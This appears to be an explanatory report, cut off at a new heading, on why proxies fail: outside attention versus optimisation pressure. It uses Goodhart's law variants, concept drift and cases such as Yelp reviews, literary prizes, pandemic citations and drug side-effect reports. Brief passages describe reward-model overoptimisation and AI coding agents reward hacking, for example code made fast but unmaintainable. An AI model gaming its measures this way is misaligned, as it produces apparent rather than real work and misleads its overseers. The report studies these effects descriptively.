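# Outside attention and optimisation pressure as causes of proxy failure

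## What does it mean for a proxy to fail, and which two causes are compared?

A proxy is a measure that stands in for something harder to observe. For example, search volume can stand in for the number of people who are ill, exam scores for learning, and star ratings for a restaurant's quality. A proxy fails when it stops moving with the thing it replaces. This report compares two causes of failure, which often look alike in the data. The first is outside attention, which can change who produces the data and why. The second is optimisation pressure, which people can put on the measure by picking whatever scores highest, training a system to score well, rewarding good scores or faking them.

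Both causes can affect star ratings on Yelp, a site where customers review local businesses. Imagine a restaurant whose rating has tracked the quality of its food fairly well for years. A video about the owner goes viral, and hundreds of people who have never eaten there post reviews. A year later, after the video has been forgotten, the owner buys fifty five-star reviews. The rating changes both times, although the food stays the same.

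Yelp treats reviews prompted by public attention and paid reviews as separate problems. In its 2025 Trust & Safety Report, the company says it placed more than 1,190 "Unusual Activity Alerts" on American business pages that gained public attention and then received an influx of reviews not based on first-hand experience. It placed another 266 alerts where the attention came from an incident of alleged discrimination. Viral social media posts prompted 75% of the incidents. In such cases, Yelp may temporarily disable posting on the page. It also placed 128 alerts worldwide for paid reviews, each after evidence that someone had offered money or another incentive. Its staff infiltrate online groups that trade reviews and report them to the platforms that host them. A single review can involve both attention and pressure, since a stranger who leaves one star over a news story may well want the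 rating to fall.

### Three ways for a measure to be wrong

The notation here comes from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). A system can be in many states *s*. The goal, *G(s)*, is what the decision-maker cares about. The proxy, *M(s)*, is the number the decision-maker can see and has to act on. For the restaurant, *G* is the quality of the food and *M* is the star rating.

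Their scheme has no term for attention, so this report adds *A*, which covers how many people look at, search for or rate something, and which people they are. An attention shock is a sudden change in *A* that did not come from a change in *G*. The definition excludes changes that come from *G* because the proxy should respond to those. If the chef leaves, the food gets worse and angry regulars rush to leave ratings, the rating ought to fall, and it is still a good proxy if it does.

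Failure can mean that the level is wrong. Suppose holidaymakers fill a town every August and rate every restaurant half a star too high. Every value of *M* is off, but the order of the restaurants stays the same, so someone choosing where to have dinner loses nothing. This kind of error does matter to a hospital that plans its beds from search volume, because it needs to know how many people are ill, not just which weeks had more.

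Failure can also mean that the ranking is wrong. For example, a viral video might move one restaurant above a better neighbour to the top of a list. The correlation between *M* and *G* across a thousand restaurants would hardly change, but a diner who picked the top restaurant would choose the worse of the two.

Alternatively, the link itself may be gone, so that food with a high rating is no more likely to be good than food with a low one. Most real cases probably lie between an intact link and none. A correlation coefficient will show the link weakening, but it does not change when every *M* rises by the same amount, so anyone who watches only the correlation will miss an error that affects only the level of *M*.

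Manheim and Garrabrant use the term *Goodhart effect* only when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. This definition excludes an error of level, as well as a collapse caused by a news story when nobody is optimising anything.

### Concept drift, and where it comes from

Machine-learning researchers have a broader term, *concept drift*, for a change over time in the process that generates the data. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, made it exact. Let *X* stand for the inputs that a model receives and *Y* for the outcome it predicts. The concept at time *t* is the joint distribution of the two, which records how often each combination of input and outcome turns up. Drift has occurred between times *t* and *u* whenever

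$$P_t(X,Y) \neq P_u(X,Y).$$

The definition is silent on causes, so it covers viral videos and bought reviews alike.

The joint distribution $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$ can change through either factor. Covariate drift is a change in $P(X)$, the mix of inputs. Class drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the relation between inputs and outcome. Either drift is "pure" if the other factor stays the same. In an example from Webb and colleagues, two types of product each make up half of the total, and each has a defect one time in ten. One type's defect rate then halves while the mix stays the same, which is pure class drift. If both defect rates had instead stayed at one in ten while one type's share rose to 80%, it would have been pure covariate drift.

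For a proxy, *M* takes the place of *X* and *G* takes the place of *Y*. If several good restaurants open in a town, high ratings become more common, but a high rating still means what it meant before. If people review restaurants where they never ate, a rating of 4.5 no longer implies the same food, and anyone who relies on the old relation will misjudge it. Kelly and co-authors argued in 1999, as Webb and colleagues report, that a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is the most important kind because a model has to change with it to stay accurate. Tsymbal held in 2004 that the mix of inputs matters as well, since errors on a rare type of case do more harm once that type becomes common.

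Drift can also be brief, as in *blip drift*, where a different concept replaces the usual one for a very short time. For example, an online store's sales figures on Cyber Monday are unlike those of almost any other day. Researchers disagree about whether a model should adapt to a blip, because a model that adapts and then fails to switch back loses accuracy once the blip ends. A week of viral reviews looks much like a blip, while an owner who buys a few reviews every month produces a slower change.

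*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on models whose predictions alter the thing they predict, distinguishes exogenous from endogenous change. Exogenous change comes from factors outside the deployed model and largely independent of it. The review's example is an ageing population, which alters a hospital's patients whatever software the hospital runs. Endogenous change comes from decisions or actions that follow from the model's deployment. For instance, a triage system may alter which patients arrive while the medical relation between symptoms and illness stays the same. A model that flags patients likely to return to hospital may prompt follow-up care that keeps them at home, which changes the relation between patients' characteristics and their chance of returning. Drift that the model causes in this way is called performative drift.

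Fybish and Susnjak use "exogenous" to mean outside the deployed model, a boundary that does not coincide with the one between attention and optimisation. If a newspaper story sends a crowd to a restaurant's page, the change is exogenous to the review site. If the site's own list of trending places sends the crowd, the change is endogenous, although nobody has gamed anything and the crowd may behave in exactly the same way. Reviews bought by the owner also come from outside the site's software, but they are a response to the system because the owner buys them to influence a rating that steers customers. In a hospital example that Fybish and Susnjak class as a feedback loop, a patient who knows that "high-risk" people receive extra care exaggerates symptoms at the discharge interview.

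They add that work on such gaming mostly assumes that it changes the features while the underlying distribution stays fixed. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), manipulation changes the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, and does so endogenously, once somebody acts on the estimated relationship. This second description seems to fit a proxy better. Patients who exaggerate are no sicker than before, so a smaller share of the people who report severe symptoms is now truly at risk. A crowd of uninformed reviewers has the same kind of effect on a star rating, so one cannot identify the cause of the drift from its form.

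### Pressure without a schemer

Optimisation pressure is any selection, intervention, training or incentive that favours high values of the proxy. It often involves someone cheating, but selecting for high values is enough. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a case with cheating, in which the training data are clean but agents later manipulate the inputs, knowing what the manipulation will cost them.

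In the basic set-up of Manheim and Garrabrant, a regulator picks a cut-off *c* and admits only states where *M(s)* ≥ *c*. Nobody intervenes in the system or reacts to the rule. Suppose the score *M* equals true quality *G* plus random error. States that pass a high cut-off do so partly through quality and partly through lucky error, so their quality is on average lower than their score. A travel editor who prints the ten best-rated restaurants in a city applies this kind of pressure without writing or buying any reviews. Two of the four variants of Goodhart's law that the paper distinguishes require only selection.

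Training can also make a proxy fail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies what happens when a system optimises against a reward model, which is trained on human judgments and produces a score used to train another model. The results were not expected to capture active manipulation of the proxy, because the models of the time were too weak for it, and the paper warns that its scaling laws might not hold for systems capable of manipulation. It also gives a hypothetical case in which the proxy fails without manipulation. Suppose long answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long. The reward model may learn to use length as a feature, and selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers of no higher quality.

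Optimisation pressure does not always ruin a proxy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that earlier formal work had shown the outcome to depend on how thick the goal's tail is relative to the tail of the discrepancy between goal and proxy. Roughly, picking the top scorers remains sensible if extreme quality is more common than extreme errors, but if extreme errors are more common, the very highest scores will be mostly error.

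Goodhart's law came out of British monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, found a fairly stable statistical relation between the public's demand for money and variables such as interest rates. The Bank used this relation as one argument for dropping direct controls on bank lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates. By 1973, as Goodhart (1997) recounts in *Whither Now?*, the relation had broken down for broad money. In Sydney in 1975 he remarked, half in jest, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern worded the better-known version, about a measure that becomes a target, in 1997.

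Both kinds of cause were at work in that episode. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2015), Goodhart grants that the oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property boom and bust would have loosened monetary relationships anyway. Equations of this type performed poorly in most developed countries. But he noticed that the worst breakdown almost always occurred in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. The shocks affected every measure, while the pressure fell only on the chosen one. He called this limited empirical observation, which seems fair. Central banks had tended to choose whichever measure had looked most stable up to then, and some of that stability was presumably luck. When that luck ran out, the chosen measure would become more like the others, but this alone would not make it the worst.

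### The same correlation, different repairs

The cause of a proxy's failure matters to anyone trying to fix it, as an invented example shows. Suppose restaurant quality in a city has a variance of 1, and each restaurant's rating equals its quality plus independent error with a variance of 0.25, with both quality and error normally distributed. The correlation between rating and quality is then $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.89. If rating and quality are both measured from the city average, the best estimate of a restaurant's quality is 0.8 times its rating.

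An attention shock then brings different numbers of uninformed reviewers to different restaurants, which raises the variance of the error to 1.5 and lowers the correlation to 0.63. The best estimate of quality is now only 0.4 times the rating, so a guide that still multiplies by 0.8 places every restaurant twice as far from the average as the best estimate does.

Before the shock, if the travel editor looks only at the top tenth of restaurants by rating, the correlation within that group is about 0.64, almost the same as in the whole city after the shock. But the reviews are no different and the multiplier is still 0.8. In the language of drift, only the mix of inputs has changed. These restaurants have an average rating of 1.96 and an average quality of 1.57, so they fall short of their ratings by a predictable amount but still make a very good list. The same cut-off after the attention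 shock would give an average quality of only 1.11.

The editor can keep the rating and mark the winners down by the known factor. Pausing reviews or re-estimating the relation would gain nothing. After the attention shock the old factor is wrong, so it makes sense for the editor to set the strangers' reviews aside, wait for the crowd to leave, or estimate a new factor if it stays. Neither set of repairs suits a city where owners buy reviews. Waiting does not help there, because owners have a reason to keep buying as long as ratings bring in customers, and a new formula that still relies on ratings gives them a reason to buy more.

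## How does outside attention break a proxy that nobody is optimising?

The restaurant's rating went wrong because strangers who had never eaten there reviewed it after its viral video. But attention can also spoil a measure when everyone who contributes to it is honest and well informed. Attention can enlarge the audience, change who is in it, give people a new reason to act, or change the standard they judge by.

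### From attention to error, step by step

A larger audience matters most for totals, such as citations, downloads or votes. If every researcher who sees a paper has the same small chance of citing it, a paper with twice the readers will collect about twice the citations without being any better. Other papers don't have to lose readers for this to happen. *Measuring the impact of hits* (Medo and Rozanova, 2026) compared how fast interest in existing items faded when a hit appeared and when nothing new did. On the BBC's sports pages, comments on older articles fell off only about 2% faster after a hit, a difference that could easily be chance. In 36 years of American box-office figures, a hit film reduced other films' takings by about 5% over five weeks. On Reddit, comments on other posts fell by roughly 40% at the peak of a hit, but only briefly. Publicity therefore seems mostly to add attention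 to one item rather than take it from others.

An average changes when newcomers differ from earlier contributors, but it doesn't rise just because more people contribute. The first readers of a slow, melancholy novel are mostly people who like such novels. Suppose a hundred of them give it 4.5 stars on average. Publicity then brings in a hundred readers with broader tastes, who give it an average of 3.5. The overall average drops to 4.0, although nobody has changed their mind and the text is the same.

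Attention can also change what an action means. People usually search for flu symptoms because someone in the house is ill, but after an alarming news report, healthy people search because they are worried. Both groups type the same words, so they can't be told apart in the search count. The same number of searches now implies fewer sick people, which is class drift in the terms of Webb and colleagues.

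Finally, the same person may judge the same item differently. A viewer who has heard that a film is a masterpiece may rate it lower for being merely good, and people who vote on AI models may become harder to impress as the models improve. This change is the hardest to detect because few data sets make it possible to hold both the item and the judge constant.

### A model with two shocks

A simple model shows how much damage attention can do, and to which uses of a measure. Let

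$$M = G + bA + e.$$

*A* is now the attention an item receives above its usual level, *b* is the amount by which a unit of attention moves the measure, and *e* is everything else, such as who happened to write a review. *G* and *e* are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a data set.

Before any shock, *bA* is zero for every item. The variance of *M* is 1 + 1 = 2, and its covariance with *G* is 1, so the correlation between them is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Suppose someone acts whenever *M* exceeds 2. That threshold is $2/\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, standard deviations above the mean, so about 8% of items pass it.

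If a uniform shock adds 2 to every item's score on *M*, the mean rises to 2, which is the threshold, so 50% of items pass. The ranking of items doesn't change, and the correlation is still 0.71. But a hospital that opens a ward whenever the measure passes 2 would open it six times as often. Anyone who knows the size of the shock can correct the measure by subtracting 2.

An uneven shock does a different kind of damage. Let *bA* vary between items with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and let it have nothing to do with *G*. The covariance with *G* is still 1, but the variance of *M* grows to 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, so

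$$\mathrm{corr}(M,G) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.41.$$

For normal variables with correlation *r*, the chance that the better of two random items also has the higher score is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. Here that chance falls from 75% to 63%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The share of items above the threshold rises to about 21%, even though average attention has not changed, because a wider spread puts more items at both extremes. Subtracting the same number from every score will not undo this, because the correction depends on how much attention each item received.

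The model understates the damage uniform shocks can do because it assumes that attention adds to a score without displacing what was there. If half of every restaurant's reviewers are strangers whose ratings have nothing to do with the food, *G* counts for only half as much in the average rating. With the same error as before, *M* = 0.5*G* + *e*, and the correlation is $0.5/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.45, even though every restaurant received the same crowd.

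### When attention makes a measure better

More raters also mean less noise. Suppose *e* comes from ten reviewers per restaurant, each with an independent error of variance 10, so the error in their average has variance 10/10 = 1. If publicity brings thirty more reviewers of the same kind, the variance falls to 10/40 = 0.25 and the correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.89. The publicity makes the average more accurate, but it also quadruples the number of reviews, which makes the total useless for comparing this restaurant with one that the newspapers ignored.

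The gain depends on the newcomers making independent mistakes. If the thirty newcomers at each restaurant share a bias, and that bias has a variance of 4/3 across restaurants, the error variance returns to 1 and the gain disappears.

So far attention has had nothing to do with quality, but often it does. A newspaper that profiles the best restaurants in town creates an attention shock, since no kitchen has changed, and yet the crowds go to the places with a high *G*. Let *ρ* be the correlation between attention and quality, and keep the variance of *bA* at 4. Then

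$$\mathrm{corr}(M,G) = \frac{1+2\rho}{\sqrt{6+4\rho}}.$$

At *ρ* = 0 the correlation is 0.41, as in the uneven shock. At *ρ* = 0.5 it is 0.71, the same as before the shock, and at *ρ* = 1 it is 0.95, so the shock has made *M* a much better guide to the ranking. If attention goes to bad items, as it might when scandals attract it, the correlation falls to zero at *ρ* = −0.5 and is negative below that.

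Even at the break-even point, the best estimate of *G* changes from half of *M* before the shock to a quarter of *M* after it. The old factor is therefore wrong, but the correlation does not show this.

In practice, *ρ* is hard to know. *Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation* (2015) reports that in data from Netflix and MovieLens, a film-rating site, films with more ratings have higher average ratings. This could be because good films attract more attention, or equally because people mostly watch films they expect to like.

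Items that have already received attention also tend to attract more of it. In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) simulated a market in which each choice follows either an item's quality or its popularity rank. The popularity ranking matched the quality ranking when every choice followed quality, and was unrelated to it when every choice followed popularity. A moderate amount of choosing by popularity (about 40% of choices, in the best case) raised the average quality of the items chosen. But choosing by popularity always reduced the agreement between the rankings, so popularity became a worse measure of quality even where it helped people choose.

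*Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) reaches a more optimistic result. In its model, popularity decides which few items a user inspects, and the user then takes the best of those. If the pull towards popular items is strong enough, users who compare only a handful make the popularity ranking match the quality ranking in the long run, though the top item then takes nearly the whole market. As a growing share of users simply take the bestseller, the match gets worse, until the other users can no longer restore it. The two models differ mainly in whether people still judge an item for themselves once attention has brought them to it, and that seems to be what to check in any real crowd.

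### Prizes, new readers and higher expectations

A literary prize comes close to a clean experiment because it brings a book more attention without changing its text. In *The Paradox of Publicity*, Kovács and Sharkey (2014) compared thousands of reader reviews on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. They studied 32 pairs of English-language books, each made up of a winner and a finalist for major prizes between 2007 and 2011. After the announcement, the winners gained readers, and their ratings fell more steeply than those of the finalists. According to the newspaper Dawn, the winners lost about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale over two years, while the finalists kept their high ratings.

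The researchers tested whether the prize had attracted different readers by predicting each reader's rating of a book from their past ratings of other books in the same genre. Chicago Booth Review (2014) reports that the predicted ratings for winners and losers were equal before the announcement, but that winners had lower predicted ratings afterwards. Disappointment with the prizewinner cannot have lowered the predictions, because they use only ratings of other books. The prize had drawn in people who do not usually like that kind of book.

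New readers may be only part of the explanation. Kovács and Sharkey also proposed that popularity itself provokes a backlash, because readers feel less special for liking what everyone reads. The effect of winning disappeared once they accounted for both the shift in tastes and the rise in popularity, so readers of the original kind may also have changed their standards.

Attention alone seems to have lowered the ratings, without anyone optimising them. Publishers surely used the prizes to sell more copies, but none of them can have wanted lower ratings, and the judges chose books without regard to their Goodreads scores.

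Whether the rating got worse as a measure depends on what *G* is. If *G* is how much devotees of the genre will enjoy the book, the newcomers made a good proxy worse. If *G* is how much an ordinary buyer will enjoy it, the old rating was too high, because it came from self-selected readers. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026), in a summary of earlier research, notes that self-selection biases average ratings and that early buyers differ from later ones in ways that leave later readers worse off if nobody corrects for them. Under either definition, comparing the winner's rating with that of a book without a prize now mixes two audiences.

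*Quality Disclosures and Disappointment* (Rossi and Schleef, 2024) found that MovieLens users rated films about 0.04 stars lower after an Oscar nomination than users with similar tastes had rated the same films before it. The study covered nominations from 1995 to 2019 and estimated each user's tastes with a recommendation algorithm trained on ratings from at least 40 days before each announcement. Less experienced users accounted for most of the drop, perhaps because they rely more on awards when they choose a film.

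This effect is small. Rossi and Schleef show that within an 80-day window, the ratings of nominated films fell by only 0.018 stars relative to those of other films. The drop grows to 0.033 stars without the first fifteen days after the announcement, when many raters had probably seen the film before they heard the news. HEC Paris' *When Oscar Nominations Make Audiences Harsher* (2026) makes the effect look larger by quoting a fall of 0.144 stars, from 3.841 to 3.697, which is the raw gap between all ratings before nominations and all ratings after them, however many years later.

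The fall among these users was about 0.04 stars with or without matching on taste. For the weeks around a nomination, then, harsher judgment seems to explain more than a change of audience does, whereas the book study put more emphasis on the change of audience. But the method needs users with a rating history, so it presumably misses people who joined the site because of the Oscars. An audience also has much more time to change over two years than over a few weeks.

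### Citations during the pandemic

A citation count is a total, so a larger audience raises it directly. In *Massive covidization of research citations and the citation elite*, Ioannidis, Bendavid and colleagues (2022) used the Scopus database to count citations to 5.7 million items published between January 2020 and August 2021. Papers on COVID-19 made up 4% of the items but received 20% of the citations, and they were 98 of the 100 most cited. Among papers published in 2020, those on COVID-19 had on average 8.4 times as many citations as the others, and 20.9 times as many in the field of general and internal medicine.

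The surge in attention was uneven even among COVID-19 articles. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* reports that these averaged 16.0 citations, compared with 4.05 for other articles from the same period, with standard deviations of about 132 and 19 respectively. More than a third of the COVID-19 articles had no citations, while one early description of patients in Wuhan had over 33,000.

Better papers might explain some of the gap, but probably not much. *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications* compares original articles that leading medical journals published in the same month of 2020. The 13 on COVID-19 had a median of 83.5 citations a month, compared with 2.5 for the 52 on other subjects. All had passed selection at journals of the same rank. Ioannidis and colleagues also cite work finding that, in the most influential journals, COVID-19 papers had weaker designs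 than other papers. But they knew of no large study that compared quality scores with citations for COVID-19 papers, so nobody can say how far the correlation between the two fell.

Among 84,757 scientists with at least 100 citations to recent work, citations to recent papers on subjects other than COVID-19 had a correlation of 0.46 with career-long citations. For COVID-19 papers the correlation was −0.03. A virologist who had long worked on coronaviruses rose from rank 48,045 to rank 362 in a year. Twelve of the 70 health scientists in the top 100 were editors or journal staff who wrote a great deal in their own journals and were not active researchers.

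The correlation of −0.03 needs careful interpretation, partly because career citations are not the same as quality either. Established scientists could also reach a hundred recent citations without working on COVID-19, while a COVID-19 paper was by far the easiest way for a newcomer to reach that number. That alone would lower the correlation in this sample, though I doubt it explains the whole difference.

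Whether this was an attention shock depends on what citations are a proxy for. If they are a proxy for rigour, it was one, because the pandemic changed how much attention papers received without changing how rigorous they were. If they are a proxy for usefulness to other researchers, an early account of a new disease was more useful than most papers, so its citation count should have risen.

Most people who cited COVID-19 papers were presumably trying to understand the disease, but journals may have had another motive for publishing them. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that journals and editors are anxious to raise their impact factors, which depend on citations, and infer that the attraction of publishing on COVID-19 "must have been very strong", though they did not measure this motive. If they are right, outside attention came before optimisation pressure, because the surge in citations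 created a reward for publishing on the disease.

The surge then faded. In August 2021, 97 of the 100 most-cited papers from 2020 were about COVID-19. *Covidization and decovidization of the scientific literature and scientific workforce* (Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that three years later the number was 65 for papers from 2020 and 5 for papers from 2024. A ranking of new papers thus recovers by itself once attention moves on, but a scientist's career total does not, because old citations still count.

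### Reports of a drug's side effects

Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to national databases, and regulators watch the counts for signs of harm. The database run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no reliable figure for how many people take each drug, so a count of reports cannot be converted into a rate. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* describes the resulting problem of *notoriety bias*, in which publicity prompts reports of an already known side effect, whether or not it has become more common.

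In 2017 New Zealand's government drug-buying agency moved 45,000 patients who took the antidepressant venlafaxine to a generic version. Newspapers ran stories about patients' complaints in February and April 2018, and the country's main television news did so from September to November. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted reports of problems with the drug. These averaged 6 a month before the coverage, 25.5 a month after the newspaper stories and 79 a month while the television items ran. Reporting was not significantly different from its original level between the two waves of coverage or after the second. The monthly figures varied a great deal during the television coverage, and the increase is only just statistically significant, but a change in the pill is very unlikely to explain reports that rose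 and fell with the news coverage.

Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24. Reports of side effects that the items had not mentioned also rose, but by less. Reports of dizziness, for example, went from 0.2 a month to 7.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect come to feel it, or blame the drug for a symptom they would have had anyway. But the counts are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the news prompted people to report reactions they would otherwise have kept to themselves. They cite estimates that fewer than 10% of adverse reactions reach a national database. If patients felt worse because of the coverage, attention changed their health as well as the count. Those reports would still matter to a doctor who wants to know how patients are doing,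 even though a regulator who wants to know what the chemical does should discount them.

Pressure on the measure is also harder to rule out here. Some patients wanted the old version back, and a doctor argued on air that it should remain available. The second television item reported that more than 200 people had complained of reactions. A viewer might well have seen another report as a vote against the decision. No data on motives exist, and most of the reports may have only described symptoms.

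Official warnings have a less certain effect. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* notes that French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after a warning in 2001. It suggests that doctors may have learned to recognise the condition. If so, attention made the count more complete, and the earlier, lower count was misleading.

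The broadest test found almost no sign that FDA alerts increase reporting. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) examined 100 drugs that had received FDA alerts. For 43 of them, they could also set a sham alert, an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, and rose by half or more after 7 of each. Earlier studies that found an effect had mostly looked at one drug or one group of drugs, which researchers may have picked because the surge was already visible. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., a company that analyses this database and would benefit if it were reliable, but the sham dates are a sensible control and the result deserves weight.

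The FDA had no reason to want more reports for their own sake, so its alerts are closer to a case of pure attention than the New Zealand campaign is. But Hoffman and colleagues compared the two quarters before an alert with the two quarters after it and left out the quarter in which the alert appeared. They would have missed a burst of reports that began with the alert and died down within weeks.

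## Where does attention-driven drift fall among the four variants of Goodhart's law?

Whether Goodhart's law applies depends on the mechanism, though people often cite it whenever a measure goes wrong. No publisher wanted a prizewinner's ratings to fall, and the FDA gains nothing from extra reports of a side effect it has already announced. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a 2017 blog post, Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. He and Manheim gave simple models of each in a 2018 paper. Neither work discusses attention shocks, so any match between a variant and an attention case is an inference from the definitions.

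### Regressional: attention as extra noise

Like the travel editor, anyone who selects for high scores also selects for whatever else raises them. This is regressional Goodhart, and its model is the goal plus noise:

$$M = G + \text{normal}(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

Garrabrant's example is basketball, where height is a proxy for ability. Height helps, but the best player at the time was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse. A scout who knows only the candidates' heights should still pick the tallest. Garrabrant therefore considers this variant the most benign of the four, but also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ.

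Attention fits easily into the noise term, but the regressional effect comes from selection with μ and σ² held fixed. In the earlier model, M = G + bA + e, the shocks changed these parameters. The uniform shock raised μ from 0 to 2, and the uneven shock raised σ² from 1 to 5. After the uneven shock, the error due to attention still averages zero across all items. But if an editor lists the top tenth by score, the list's average score is 4.3, of which 2.9 comes from attention, 0.7 from other error and only 0.7 from quality. Before the shock, the same rule gave an average quality of 1.2. Attention has made the editor's regressional problem worse, but a librarian who files every score without selecting any doesn't have this problem. A hospital that estimates patient numbers from the raw level can go wrong without selecting anything, but its error is not regressional.

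*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, argues that the regressional variant is not Goodhart's law. Even among the tallest players, the taller ones are still better on average, so height has not become a worse measure there. The correlation is usually lower within a selected group, as it was on the travel editor's list, but the underlying relation between measure and target is unchanged. Attention drift is nearly the opposite, because the measure gets worse even for people who never select on it.

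Some later work uses "regressional Goodhart" more loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the variants to AI coding agents, defines it as a correlation that degrades under optimisation pressure. For example, an agent told to make a program fast may write code that nobody can maintain. This definition covers a measure that gets worse, but only if optimisation pressure makes it worse.

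### Extremal: the world moves without a selector

A proxy can also fail because it reaches values at which nobody has checked it. Height predicts basketball ability among people of ordinary height, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, would have struggled to play because he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways in which this happens. In *model insufficiency*, the measure relies on a simplification that is roughly right within the observed range. They write it as M = G(s) + G′(s), where the second term is in effect what the simplification gets wrong. For example, an analyst may fit a straight line to a curve because the curvature is too slight to notice. Selection for high scores then leads to states where the curvature matters. In a *change in regime*, the relation itself differs beyond some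 point *a*:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

An example is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit, where the wind does more damage than expected from the reading.

Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example in which the proxy and the goal are correlated normal variables, restricted to points inside a large circle. Some points are drawn at random, and the one with the highest proxy value is chosen. As the number of draws grows, the chosen point at first improves on both variables. With enough draws, however, it approaches the point on the circle's edge where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is at zero. Without the circle, this reversal would not happen, but the regressional shortfall would remain.

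The citation counts from the pandemic look like a case of extremal Goodhart. The link between citations and rigour among ordinary papers is a poor guide to the rigour of a paper with tens of thousands of citations, such as the early description of patients in Wuhan. But that paper's count became extreme because the disease changed what researchers needed to read, not because someone was selecting for citations.

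In the regime model, every value below *a* keeps its old meaning, but an attention shock can change the meaning of ordinary values too. After the newspaper stories about venlafaxine in New Zealand, a monthly count that would once have been alarming was about average. A regulator could not have set a fixed limit above which to distrust the count, because the right limit changed with the news.

### The ignored additional cause

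Whether an attention shock acts more like noise or more like a new regime depends on how the attention is distributed. Manheim and Garrabrant come closest to this question in a short passage on what they call an *ignored additional cause*. In one version, the metric has several causes, and the goal is related to only some of them. A regulator who overlooks one of the others, *X*, believes that the metric is the goal plus ordinary error, when in fact

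$$\text{Metric} \sim \text{normal}(X + \text{Goal},\ \sigma_m^2).$$

Substituting *bA* for *X* gives M = G + bA + e. If *X* has the same kind of distribution as the error the regulator already assumed, it adds noise and worsens the regressional problem. If its distribution is different, the regulator's model is insufficient, which is an extremal problem. If *X* contains some nonlinearity, the result is a change in regime.

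An invented example shows how much the distribution of attention's effect matters. In two cities, restaurant quality and ordinary error each have a variance of 1. In the first city, the effect of attention on scores is normally distributed. In the second, one restaurant in a hundred goes viral and gains 10 points, and the rest gain nothing. In both cities, attention is independent of quality and its effect on scores has a variance of 0.99, so the correlation between score and quality is 0.58. The average quality of the selected restaurants is as follows.

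| | Top 5% by score | Top 1% by score |
|---|---|---|
| No attention shock | 1.46 | 1.88 |
| First city: normally distributed attention | 1.19 | 1.54 |
| Second city: one restaurant in a hundred goes viral | 1.22 | 0.00 |

In the first city, a stricter list is still better than a looser one, though worse than it would have been without the shock. In the second city, the top 1% consists almost entirely of the viral restaurants, whose quality is only average. An editor there who shortens the list from 5% to 1% makes it much worse, and couldn't have predicted this from the correlation.

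*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows how much more harm thick-tailed errors can do than normally distributed ones. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal becomes negative among the highest scores. Real attention is probably closer to the thick-tailed case than to the normal one. For example, a few COVID-19 articles received an enormous number of citations, while many received none.

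Attention may also depend on quality, as when newspapers write about the best restaurants. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When both have light tails, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. The paper also gives an example in which overoptimisation occurs when the error has a heavy tail and the goal has a light one.

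For a nonlinear case, suppose a newspaper prints the name of every restaurant rated above 4.5, and its readers then add glowing reviews of those restaurants. Attention raises ratings a lot above 4.5 but not below it, so the gap between *M* and *G* jumps at that point.

An attention shock differs from the ignored cause in its timing. In the ignored-cause model, the regulator is wrong from the start. But someone who learned the relation in quiet years, when every restaurant had its usual attention, could leave attention out without losing accuracy, because a constant cannot explain differences between restaurants. Their model became wrong later, when attention changed. The passage therefore explains how attention distorts a selection, but not how a sound measure deteriorates.

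Once people notice the attention, the second city is easier to repair. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which the goal has a variance of 1 and the proxy is always 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. The two groups of scores hardly overlap, so a Bayesian estimate that accounts for the known pattern of errors removes almost all of the noise. Similarly, an editor in the second city can subtract 10 from the obvious outliers and recover nearly the original list. This would not work in the first city, because no score there shows how much attention the restaurant received.

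### Causal: an intervention by nobody in particular

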